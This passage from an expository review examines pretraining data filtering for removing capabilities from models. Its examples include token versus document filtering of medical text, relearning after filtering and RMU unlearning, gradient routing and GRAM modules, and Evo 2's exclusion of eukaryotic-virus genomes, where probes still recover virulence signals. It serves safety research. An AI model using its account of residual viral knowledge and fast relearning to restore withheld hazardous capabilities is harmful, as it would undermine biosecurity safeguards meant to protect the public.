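where zᵢ is the token at position i, z₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before it, ℓᵢ is the error in predicting it, and mᵢ is 1 for a masked token and 0 for any other. A masked token contributes nothing when its own turn comes, but it remains in z₍<ᵢ₎ for all the tokens that follow.

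With token removal, the team also replaced each medical token with a neutral placeholder in z₍<ᵢ₎, so the model never reads the token.

| Method | Does the model read the medical token? | Does it practise predicting it? | Does it learn from the benign text nearby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Not in withheld documents | Not in withheld documents | No |
| Loss masking | Yes | No | Yes |
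| Token removal | No | No | Yes, with gaps |

Suppose the filter labels only "botulism" in the sentence "She caught botulism from a jar of home-canned beans, and the family sued the shop." Under loss masking, the model still uses "botulism" to predict "jar" and "beans", so it can learn that the word goes with badly preserved food. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that masking may let a model build useful representations of medical words this way. Under removal, the model learns only that something people can catch goes with jars and beans.

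Some tokens do more harm as context than others. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* studies corrupted text, not dangerous knowledge, but it found that one kind of corruption did more damage when the model read the wrong token than when it was trained to predict it. Masking alone would leave that larger effect in place, because the model would still read the token.

A loss-masked model isn't strictly a never-exposed baseline, because its input still included all the medical text in its corpus. A model trained with token removal comes closer, because its input included only the medical tokens the classifier missed. But its training text was full of gaps that show where the medical passages were and how long they ran.

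### Withholding from 3% to 50% of the tokens

Medical text is scattered through FineWeb-Edu. By the token classifier's count, about 23% of documents contain no medical tokens, 37% are more than one-tenth medical, and the remaining 40% contain some medical tokens but are at most one-tenth medical. A document filter has to either drop the mostly benign documents in this last group or let their medical tokens through.

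The document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical. According to the autoencoder labels, half of the tokens in those documents were benign, so the filter would remove a substantial amount of benign text. It would also leave medical text in much of the corpus. About 77% of all documents contain at least one medical token, so at least 59% of all documents would pass the filter and still contain some medical text. Much of that text may be trivial, such as a mention of a headache in a short biography.

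To compare the two kinds of filter, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters, varying the threshold so that the filters withheld between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on medical and on biology articles. The goal was high medical loss and low biology loss. At the same medical loss, models trained with a token filter had lower biology loss than models trained with a document filter.

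Stricter filters raised medical loss further, but they also raised the other losses. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they lowered their threshold. Filtering by token reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. When a filter removes half the tokens, many of them can't have been medical.

For their main experiments, the team chose the threshold with the best F1 on held-out web text. F1 weights false positives and false negatives equally, so someone building a baseline model never exposed to medical text would have reason to choose a stricter threshold.

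### Compute slowdown

A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Rathi and Radford converted it into computation. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of compute C_f has a medical loss of L_f. An unfiltered model could have reached L_f with a smaller amount, C_b. The slowdown is

C_f / C_b.

If the ratio is 10, filtering wasted nine tenths of the compute for medicine. To find C_b, the team trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted loss against compute. With both axes on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, so loss falls roughly as C^(−α) for some small α. C_b is the compute at which that line reaches L_f.

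For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was more than 7000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The two slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 230, even though the model size, original corpus and target capability were the same.

If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model's size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. By this rough conversion, a 30-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and a 7000-fold slowdown means that it roughly matches one with about 22 million.

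The second of these is smaller than any model in the main series. By the same rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model used about 900 times as much compute as the 61-million-parameter one, so the 7000 figure appears to depend on extending the line beyond its smallest model. The figure is better read as "thousands" than as a precise measurement.

The gap between the two filters is real, but it looks much larger in compute than in loss. If L_b is the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute as the filtered one, the slowdown is (L_f / L_b)^(1/α). With α = 0.05, for illustration, a slowdown of 30 requires a loss about 19% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 7000 requires one about 56% higher.

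Loss comparisons are also biased towards masking, because a model that was never trained to produce medical words will assign them low probabilities even if it has picked up some medicine from context. Rathi and Radford recognise this, so they also tested their largest models on questions.

### Exam questions, botulism and the common cold

On MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, all the filtered models scored close to chance. The token-filtered models did only modestly worse than the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and the medical part of MMLU, despite the huge difference in slowdown. The accuracy gap is small partly because scores near chance can't fall much further.

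Scores on the MMLU subjects outside medicine and biology did not change. Biology scores fell slightly with token filtering, possibly because some biology questions concern the human body, which is on the medicine side of the boundary.

The baselines differ more clearly in their free-form answers. The team trained the models to chat, asked them questions that people had typed into search engines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also named food, but listed the wrong germs and toxins. The loss-masked model attributed botulism to bullying and social media. The model trained with token removal described it as a kind of cell division.

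When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models made a different error. They took "cold" to mean low temperature and gave thresholds in degrees. Filtering had removed the word's medical sense but left its ordinary one. A test that only checked whether a model recognised the word would have missed this.

The published numbers for the free answers differ. The main text reports that token-filtered models were correct 10 times less often and coherent and relevant 4 times less often, while a figure caption gives up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for the other two. By either set of numbers, correctness fell much more than coherence or relevance.

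The fall in coherence matters when these models serve as baselines, because an edited model could differ from them simply by writing better English. Claude Sonnet 4 judged coherence only by whether a reply read like fluent English, so some replies failed at a much more basic level than medical knowledge.

### How quickly the baselines relearn medicine

Models trained with the three kinds of filtering also relearn medicine at different speeds. Rathi and Radford trained each model further on PubMed articles until it matched the unfiltered model's medical loss. For comparison, they did the same with an unfiltered model first treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the unwanted text.

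At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens of medical text as the RMU model, the loss-masked model needed 3 times as many, and the token-removal model needed 13 times as many. The token-removal model therefore needed nearly nine times as much medical text as the document-filtered one.

Suppose an edited model needs four times as much text as the RMU model to relearn medicine. It would appear to have less medical knowledge than the document-filtered baseline but much more than the baseline trained with token removal. Anyone who uses relearning speed as evidence therefore has to choose in advance which baseline to compare against.

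Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller fraction of their original training compute to relearn what filtering had removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models of protein sequences and found that the fraction grew with model size. The results may conflict partly because the fractions have different denominators. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

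### Wrong labels

To find out how much classifier errors matter, Rathi and Radford made their classifier worse on purpose. They took its labels and flipped each one with probability r, so that some medical tokens became benign and some benign ones medical. The classifier already agreed with the autoencoder on only 89% of tokens. A label is right after this treatment if it was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and flipped, so the new error rate is

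1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r.

With no flips this is 11%. Flipping one label in 20 raises it to about 15%, and flipping one in 10 raises it to about 19%.

When the labels were at their best, a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but at high error rates, further errors changed little. A developer who slightly improves a good classifier may therefore get a much better baseline. For the same reason, a published slowdown doesn't carry over to a similar filter with slightly worse labels.

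Random flips are an imperfect model of real mistakes. They let through a small sample of every medical topic, with phrases broken up. A real classifier is more likely to consistently miss a particular kind of text, such as patients' slang for their symptoms, which would leave one part of medicine nearly intact and remove the rest. This might hardly change the average loss over research articles.

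Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested missing labels instead of wrong ones. They trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus small collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When only half of the training data had labels, the filter had to treat the rest as harmless, so it removed only half of the relevant text. This had little effect. On the subjects they were supposed to lack, the filtered models performed as well as an unfiltered model that had used 85% of the full training compute, a slowdown factor of less than 1.2.

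Token filters can be trained on crude labels. Rathi and Radford trained a token classifier on data in which each token inherited the label of its sentence or document, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. In another test, they trained stronger classifiers on labels from weaker ones. The stronger token classifier outperformed the weaker one that labeled its data, but the stronger document classifier did worse than its weaker counterpart. These results are an argument for token filtering on dangerous subjects, where experts might have time to label documents but not words.

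When loss masking began only after 40% of training, filtering became about ten times less effective. A developer who needs a never-exposed baseline therefore can't save money by taking a partly trained ordinary model and filtering the rest of its data.

### Larger models and stricter filters

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size in this study, and other teams have found the same. Roland and colleagues saw the gap grow in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They suggest this happens because a small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning grammar and common words, which it can learn from any text. In their explanation, a large model has already learned these, so more of its progress depends on learning virology, and a filtered model can't make that progress.

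Larger filtered models still have lower medical loss than smaller ones, but the gap grows because their loss falls more slowly with scale than that of unfiltered models. Maiwald and colleagues describe the same pattern for viral proteins. Filtering is therefore "more effective with scale" relative to an unfiltered model, and a large filtered model may still contain more medical knowledge than a small one.

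Rathi and Radford argue that larger models also make stricter filters more practical. In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 medical passages and 1,000 biology passages, a strict filter might withhold 995 of the medical ones and 800 of the biology ones. A small model would learn little biology from the remaining 200, but a large one, which needs fewer examples, might learn most of it. A poor classifier could therefore still be a good filter if the threshold is low enough and the model is big enough.

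The evidence for this comes from loss-masked models with up to 521 million parameters. Stricter filters brought the larger models closer to the ideal combination of high loss on medical text and low loss elsewhere. But the strictest filters still raised loss somewhat on every kind of text, and the claim that enough scale would make up for this is an extrapolation.

If a large model can learn biology from 200 passages, however, a still larger one might learn medicine from five. Rathi and Radford worry that the benefit of filtering could grow with model size up to some point and then shrink, as models become able to learn from the few samples the filter misses or from a handful of documents found with a search tool. They ask for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the related question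 of whether models can acquire unsafe capabilities from benign data that a filter has approved, and how this changes with scale.

Medicine may also be an easy case for a filter because it is a large field with its own vocabulary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

### Medical words and medical ability

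The classifier targets tokens relevant to medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford state that these are a proxy for the tokens that improve medical capability, some of which contain no medical knowledge. The screening guide in the table above may contain such tokens, as may a statistics page on conditional probability.

The large slowdown, which they take as confirmation that the proxy works well at scale, confirms this mainly for the ability to predict medical text. Diagnosis depends more on reasoning from several facts to a conclusion, and text can teach a procedure without containing the answers, as Ruis and colleagues found for mathematics. The medical exams can't show whether a model can reason this way, because a model that lacks the facts will fail either way.

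Rathi and Radford suggest filtering by influence as a possible improvement. However, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a fine-tuning experiment in which removing the most influential tenth of the documents did no better than removing a random tenth.

### Recognising a subject without knowing it

A model with no medical knowledge can still recognise medical text. Linear probes fitted to the filtered models' representations were only slightly worse at separating medical tokens from others than probes fitted to unfiltered models, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

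Rathi and Radford explain this by familiarity. A filtered model has trained on ordinary words but not on medical ones, so it can tell them apart much as a reader can tell a known language from an unknown one. Telling two unknown languages apart is harder, and the token-filtered models had similar difficulty with two medical subjects. In tests on 61-million-parameter models, probes were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease in the token-filtered models than in the unfiltered or document-filtered ones.

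Recognising medicine as a whole was enough for a model to learn to refuse health questions. After brief training on refusal examples, the model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests any more often. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

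*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse hazardous biology questions and varied how many correct answers to those questions the model also learned. Models that knew more hazardous biology tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering benign ones about virology, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 training runs). A filtered model lacks that knowledge, so it may be hard to train one to discuss vaccines but refuse questions about enhancing a virus.

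An edited model may still represent medical text differently from other text after losing its medical knowledge, because a model that never trained on medical tokens does so too. Testing whether the edited model can separate neurology from infectious disease is more informative, because in the probe results, the small token-filtered baselines did worse at this than the unfiltered model.

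## Narrow and wide subject categories

Rathi and Radford wrote their own list of medical topics and trained a classifier to find them word by word. Researchers can save work by using labels already attached to whole documents, such as a Wikipedia topic or an archive's subject code. They then only have to decide which categories to withhold. This choice is still hard when subjects overlap, because a model can learn biology from articles filed under medicine or chemistry.

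### Biology in Wikipedia, with and without its neighbours

*Beyond Data Filtering*, by Igor Shilov of the Anthropic Fellows Program and colleagues, compares a narrow boundary with a wide one. The team trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia (3.7 billion tokens), with biology as the target. They assigned each article the highest-scoring of the 64 topics in Wikipedia's classifier. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million.

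The narrow filter ("weak" in the paper) withheld only the articles labelled biology. The wide filter ("strict") also withheld medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the other categories the team considered most likely to contain biology. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on additional general text in place of the withheld articles.

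The team measured each model's loss on new articles about biology, the three adjoining subjects, and general topics (culture, geography, history and society). A model that never trained on biology can have a high loss simply because it underestimates how often biological words appear. To reduce this effect, the team first fitted a correction for each token in the vocabulary.

They then converted the losses into compute, much as Rathi and Radford did, but reported a penalty instead of a slowdown:

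compute penalty = 1 − 1 / slowdown.

A penalty of 95% is a 20-fold slowdown. A negative penalty means that the filtered model does better than the unfiltered one. The last row of the table shows a method, explained below, that confines biology to removable weights.

| Model | Biology | Adjoining subjects | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Wide filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
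| Removable weights | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Widening the filter added one point to the biology penalty and 60 points to the penalty on adjoining subjects. If compute grows with the square of model size, the narrow-filter model predicts biology about as well as an unfiltered model with 57 million parameters, and the wide-filter model about as well as one with 51 million. On the adjoining subjects, the equivalent sizes are 245 million for the narrow filter and 146 million for the wide one.

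The narrow boundary is clearly better by these figures for a baseline that should lack biology but keep medicine. The wide boundary makes more sense if the target capability draws on medicine and chemistry, since losing them would then be intended.

Both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general topics because they trained on more general text. The narrow filter made room for only about 4% more of it, so a gain equivalent to 10% more compute is surprisingly large. The team fitted the conversion curves to just four model sizes, so differences of a few points in the table may not mean much.

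### Biology learned from articles on other subjects

The wide-filter model ended with a higher biology loss even though it had trained on more general English, probably because the narrow-filter model learned some biology from the medicine, chemistry and environment articles left in its training data. An article on malaria, for example, might be filed under medicine but still describe the parasite's life cycle. Shilov and colleagues expected this effect, which resembles how GPT-2 learned some French from English documents.

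The amount is hard to determine because the published penalties are rounded, so the gap between 95% and 96% could be anything from almost zero to two points. The wide-filter model could also still learn some biology from articles on cooking, the lives of biologists or the wildlife of a region. Giving each article only one topic makes such cases more likely, because an article that scores almost as high for biology as for geography still counts as geography.

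Learning also transfers in the other direction, because biology articles help a model understand medicine. The narrow filter removed no articles labelled medicine, chemistry or environment, but the model still had a 7% penalty on those subjects. The team expects a perfect biology filter to increase this penalty, so even a filter without errors can damage adjacent benign knowledge.

The two boundaries also gave similar results when the team taught the models biology afterwards. To match the unfiltered model, the narrow-filter model needed 85 million tokens of biology, about 62% of all the biology text in the corpus, and the wide-filter model needed 92 million, about 67%. An unfiltered model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford also used for comparison, needed only 13 million.

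The experiment added all three adjoining subjects at once, so it can't show which of them contributed most to the model's knowledge of biology. The team tested only two of the eight possible boundaries: biology alone and biology with all three adjoining subjects. If most of the additional biology knowledge came from medicine, a developer could withhold medicine and keep chemistry. The team repeated the experiment with military topics as the target and history, biography and transportation as the adjoining subjects, and found similar trends.

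### Confining a subject to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues used the two filters mainly as comparisons for another method, which builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024). In gradient routing, a chosen kind of training text updates only a chosen part of the model, which the developer can later delete. In an early test, researchers assigned 20 virology-related tokens to a small part of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. After they deleted that part and retrained the model on virology text, its loss was still 0.182 higher on papers from the WMDP biology collection but only 0.032 higher on general web text. The larger increase persisted when they excluded the 20 tokens from the calculation, so the method had removed more than those words.

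In the Wikipedia experiment, the team reserved a small share of each layer's weights for biology. Articles labelled biology could update only these weights. The team trained the model on a tenth of the other articles with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learned to work without them, and trained the whole model as usual on the rest. After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero.

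The resulting model predicted biology worse than the wide-filter model, which had never trained on articles from any of the four categories, but it predicted the adjoining subjects much better. The team thinks this happened because the reserved weights, once they had specialised in biology, also absorbed much of the biology in articles with other labels.

A simpler experiment supports this explanation. The team trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, so they knew exactly which text belonged in the withheld set. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. A filter using the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

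Deleting weights may do damage that withholding text does not. When the team retrained the Wikipedia model on biology, its loss initially fell faster than that of a narrow-filter model with similar general ability. They acknowledge that the method may have removed some knowledge only superficially. The 99% penalty is less certain than the others because it corresponds to less compute than the smallest model used to fit the curve.

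If the edited model has a higher biology loss than a never-exposed baseline, the method may have removed biology that the baseline learned from other articles, or it may have damaged the model's ability to process biological text.

### GRAM and its 16 configurations

Roland and colleagues, mainly at AE Studio and in collaboration with Anthropic, extended this approach to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer for each subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token, but most of the learning happens in the module. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from that text.

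Anthropic describes the general weights as frozen while the model trains on a module's subject, but in the main experiment the team froze them for only about half of the batches from these subjects. More freezing separates the subjects better but makes the model somewhat worse overall. In tests on children's stories, the team deleted a model's modules and measured how well it still predicted the removed topics. It did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 69% of its training if the team always froze the general weights, and 89% if they never did.

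The main experiment used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp (a stand-in for specialised code). The training data included about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens for each subject. Because a developer can switch each of the four modules on or off, one training run provides 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Producing them by filtering would require 16 training runs.

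The team used separately filtered models as the standard of comparison but trained only five of the possible 16. One was trained on general text alone, and the other four each added a single subject. Of the remaining 11 configurations, only the one with every module on had a model to compare against, which was the unfiltered model.

The team also trained GRAM with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters, and with 2 and 5 billion. At each size, they compared it with one model trained on data filtered to keep virology but remove the other three subjects. GRAM performed similarly to the filtered model on the removed subjects. At 5 billion parameters, it did unusually well on virology, which the team attributes to a change in their training procedure.

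The clearest figures come from the children's stories, where the team built modules for four of the collection's 48 topics, including alien encounters and deadlines. They report a model's compute ratio, which is the fraction of the unfiltered model's training run needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as the fully trained unfiltered model.

| Method | Other topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after further training on them |
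|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A small amount of further training almost completely reversed the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied to a finished model, while GRAM and the filtered models recovered much less. By these measures, GRAM is a good approximation of filtering. But the filtered models predicted the removed topics as well as an unfiltered model did 78% of the way through its training. They could learn much of what they needed from stories on other topics.

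The writing samples show what the models did lose. One prompt describes a boy who wakes before dawn to an unfamiliar whirring sound outside. The unfiltered model continued the story with a spaceship and a green alien. The filtered model without the alien topic continued it with a robot, as did GRAM with the alien module deleted.

### How documents ended up in each subject

For the four realistic subjects, Roland and colleagues labeled each document by the collection it came from. The virology papers came from Europe PMC, an archive of life-science literature. The nuclear physics documents came from the US Department of Energy's research archive and from arXiv, where researchers post papers. The Lisp documents came from a large collection of code.

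The cybersecurity category consisted of arXiv papers filed under cryptography and security, networking, or operating systems. It is wide enough to include a paper on faster wireless networks. A sentence the team uses to illustrate the subject defines the success rate of attacks that make a machine-learning model misclassify its input. Someone trying to keep a model from helping criminals break into computers might draw a very different boundary.

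The virology category has the opposite problem, because the general text may also have contained virology. That text included 13.4 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and Roland and colleagues describe no step that removed virology from these pages. Rathi and Radford used the same collection, and their classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of its documents, counting virology as part of medicine. If just 0.3% of the web text was about viruses, the model "without virology" would have trained on about 40 million such tokens, as many as the labelled virology papers contained.

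A model that had never trained on scientific papers might predict virology papers badly just because it was unfamiliar with their distinctive format. The design rules this out by including other arXiv papers in the general text and processing them in the same way as the papers on the four subjects.

### A match with a filtered model includes its mistakes

A method that successfully imitates a filtered model also reproduces that model's boundary between subject categories. Suppose the corpus contains an online lecture on how viruses enter cells, labeled "general". The filtered model and GRAM's general weights are both trained on it. After GRAM's virology module is deleted, both models may still be able to answer questions about viral entry, and this counts as a success for GRAM because the two models match.

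The imitation also reproduces over-removal. If harmless networking papers are labelled cybersecurity, the filtered model never learns from them, and a good imitation will lack the same knowledge. Comparing the two models can't reveal either kind of error.

A filtered model is a good standard to match only when its labels fit the target. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for the filtered model. If the aim were to match that filtered model, GRAM would have failed because it was too weak on those subjects. The team reasonably counts the lower ratio as an advantage, since the purpose is to remove the subjects, and also shows results for a filtered model with complete labels.

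A missing label is also easier for GRAM to handle than a wrong one. The team switched on every module for unlabelled text and updated the whole model, so the virology module could learn from unlabelled virology. When text is labelled general, all the modules are usually off, and the general weights do most or all of the learning. Virology in the web pages has this label. GRAM's good result with missing labels therefore doesn't show that it would work on virology labelled as general text.

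Labels based on a document's source might also miss every web lecture on virology. That error wouldn't be random, and the team's technical post lists non-random label errors as a question for further research.

GRAM shares some of filtering's other limits. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues also published their post on the forum LessWrong, where commenters discussed whether GRAM would remain useful once models can work out missing knowledge or learn it from documents in a prompt. One commenter pointed out that the same question applies to filtering, and argued that both would still help because a company running a closed model could monitor what users supply, and working out the missing knowledge would take more compute. The company couldn't monitor an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

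### Next-token prediction and entangled knowledge

Anthropic cautions that the GRAM experiments measured how well models predict the next token, not how well they perform real tasks. The Wikipedia experiment has the same limitation, because its models were too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. Roland and colleagues argue that loss strongly predicts task performance, but accept that it may be an incomplete measure.

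Average loss is an imprecise measure of specialised knowledge because most words in a scientific paper are ordinary. In the team's example sentence about nuclear fission, removing the subject from the training data made words such as "fission" and "scission" much harder to predict but had almost no effect on function words. A compute ratio of 0.78 therefore doesn't mean that a model kept 78% of its knowledge of a subject.

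A low ratio can also be misleading, because a model that predicts virology papers badly may still have learned some of the reasoning or laboratory practice that a dangerous task requires.

Some dual-use abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge to separate, as Anthropic and Roland and colleagues both acknowledge. The difficulty is probably greater than the four subjects in their experiment suggest, because Lisp has its own syntax and the labelled text for each subject made up only 0.25% of the training data. The overlap was clearer in the Wikipedia experiment, where withholding biology alone made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

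## Boundaries that can be stated exactly: virus genomes, verbatim passages and grammatical constructions

People can disagree about subject labels, because an article on malaria could belong to medicine or to biology. Some targets can instead be defined by a rule that selects the same records from a corpus no matter who applies it. A database can list the host of each virus, a program can check whether two passages share a run of words, and a parser can find sentences with a given grammatical form. Researchers have filtered training data in all three ways, and in each case the models kept some of the ability that the withheld records seemed to teach.

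### A rule based on a virus's host

Evo 2, an open-weight model from the Arc Institute and its collaborators, predicts each letter of a DNA sequence from the letters before it, much as a language model predicts words. Its training data covers all domains of life but leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Eukaryotes include people and other animals, plants and fungi. The exclusion does not cover phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

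*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes the exclusion as a biosecurity measure meant to balance the benefits of releasing the weights against the risk of misuse. Evo 2's developers reported that the model predicted poorly how mutations affect these viruses, which suggested that the exclusion had worked.

The rule requires no classifier threshold or judgement about whether a particular genome is dangerous, so it treats a virus that attacks only tomatoes the same as one that infects people. If the target capability is modelling viruses that could harm people, withholding the tomato virus's genome is over-removal, even though the developers applied their rule correctly.

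The rule is also only as exact as the catalogue it relies on. Maiwald and colleagues sorted viral proteins by host for a similar experiment and had to correct some of the classifications by hand. The viral proteins outside their eukaryote category came from phages and unclassified viruses. A filter that removes viruses classified as infecting eukaryotes would therefore miss the unclassified ones, even if they infect eukaryotes.

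Viral sequences also occur inside the genomes of other organisms. Ancient retroviruses inserted their genes into our ancestors' DNA, and by common estimates their remains make up about 8% of the human genome. Because that genome is catalogued as human, a rule that withholds whole records labelled as viral would leave those sequences in the training data.

### What Evo 2 can still predict

Wei and colleagues, including researchers from Scale AI and Princeton University, tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viruses that infect people. One test used laboratory measurements of how 156,178 mutations affect traits such as growth and binding. The team ranked the mutants by the probability Evo 2 assigned to each sequence and compared this ranking with the measured one. They scored the model by the size of the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly and close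 to 0 if they are unrelated.

Evo 2's average score was 0.034, so its outputs gave almost no information about these mutations. The team then fitted linear probes to the model's internal representations, using a small share of the measurements, and tested them on the rest. The correlation rose to between 0.151 and 0.159, about the same as for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers did not exclude these viruses. Probes for virulence, measured by how deadly influenza A strains are in mice, reached a correlation of up to 0.46.

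Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, conclude that the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone". One of their own controls weakens this claim. They fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a text model that, by their account, had not trained on genetic sequences. The Evo 2 probe scored 52.8% higher on mutations and 77% higher on virulence, which puts Llama's scores at about 0.10 and 0.26. A model with no training on genomes therefore reached more than half of each Evo 2 score.

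A probe learns from the labelled examples used to fit it, so its score doesn't depend only on what the model learned in pretraining. In the influenza test, the probe might have partly learned which strains are closely related, since related strains often have similar virulence. Wei and colleagues consider a similar objection, that differences between genomes can inflate such scores. They reply that they were predicting a continuous measure for whole genomes, and that success on unseen strains is what raises concern about misuse. This is a reasonable reply about risk, but it doesn't show how much of the information came from pretraining.

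The gap between Evo 2 and Llama is still unexplained. Evo 2 could have learned something about excluded viruses from permitted genomes, because viruses share their hosts' genetic code and rely on host cells to make their proteins. Viral remains in host genomes could also have contributed. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. It also has no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, and ESM 2 has a different design and was trained on proteins instead of DNA.

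Wei and colleagues describe the predictive ability that remained after the exclusion as modest and not readily exploitable, and they note that they tested virulence for only one kind of virus.

### Matched models with and without viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues provide the missing comparison, though for proteins instead of genomes. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on a public collection of protein sequences, once with the full collection and again with different parts of it withheld. They used four boundaries, each of which withholds everything that the previous one does and more:

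- proteins from viruses that infect humans
- proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, which is Evo 2's rule
- proteins from all viruses
- proteins from all viruses, plus non-viral proteins that closely resemble them

The narrowest boundary withheld 0.11% of the collection and raised the 650-million-parameter model's average prediction error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. The widest withheld 4.8%, or about 42 times as many entries, and raised the error by 0.161 nats. The error on non-viral proteins changed by less than 0.01 nats at either setting, so widening the boundary did little damage to adjacent benign knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, by contrast, withholding the subjects next to biology made the model much worse at them.

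The narrower filters mostly affected the viral families they withheld. A model trained without human-infecting viruses still predicted proteins from most other viral families about as well. This suggests that exact boundaries can work well, because the models learned each family mainly from its own proteins and gained little from related ones. It also means that "trained without viruses" and "trained without human viruses" describe baselines with different knowledge.

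The effect of withholding viral proteins varied widely between virus families, however. In the 3-billion-parameter model, withholding them all lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124 on average. Most of this drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342 across six datasets. For the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018 across nine. The model may have learned nearly as much about influenza from other proteins as it would have from influenza proteins. Or the unfiltered model may have learned little about influenza too, which is plausible because models of this design are relatively weak on viral proteins.

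Even the widest boundary left some ability in place. On one set of viral mutation tests, the largest model trained without viral proteins or their close relatives had a correlation of 0.141. The published figures imply about 0.26 for the unfiltered model, so the filtered model kept more than half of it. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences are uncertain. In their study and in Wei and colleagues' study, further training on the kind of data that had been withheld restored much of the lost performance.

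### Withholding a passage by word overlap

Copyright and privacy disputes often concern a particular passage, such as a paragraph from a novel. A rule to withhold every copy of that passage must define how similar a text has to be to count as a copy, because copies may have a different date, a missing comma or a few extra words.

The usual method is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Let G_n(x) be the set of all n-grams in a passage x. Then x counts as a member of a training corpus D if

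G_n(x) ∩ G_n(y) ≠ ∅ for at least one document y in D.

A document counts as a match if it shares a single run of n tokens with the passage. If n is the full length of the passage, only exact copies count. A smaller n also catches altered copies, but it catches text that merely shares a phrase as well.

Suppose the passage to withhold is "The Ashby family name comes from Yorkshire and first appears in 1273", which has 12 words. The table shows what happens to four other texts when each word counts as one token.

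| Text in the corpus | Longest shared run | n = 12 | n = 9 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 12 words | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| The same sentence with "1274" at the end | 11 words | Keep | Withhold | Withhold |
| "The Selby family name comes from Yorkshire and first appears in 1190" | 9 words | Keep | Withhold | Withhold |
| "His name comes from Yorkshire dialect" | 4 words | Keep | Keep | Withhold |

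If the corpus contains only the last three texts, a model trained on it counts as never exposed to the passage at n = 12 but as exposed at n = 9, even though the model and its training data are the same. At n = 12, the model can learn the whole sentence except its final digit. At n = 4, the filter withholds a remark about dialect that contains no information about the Ashby family.

### How many withheld passages the models still completed

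Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested several values of n by training models from scratch. They first trained models with about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. For each training document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 documents.

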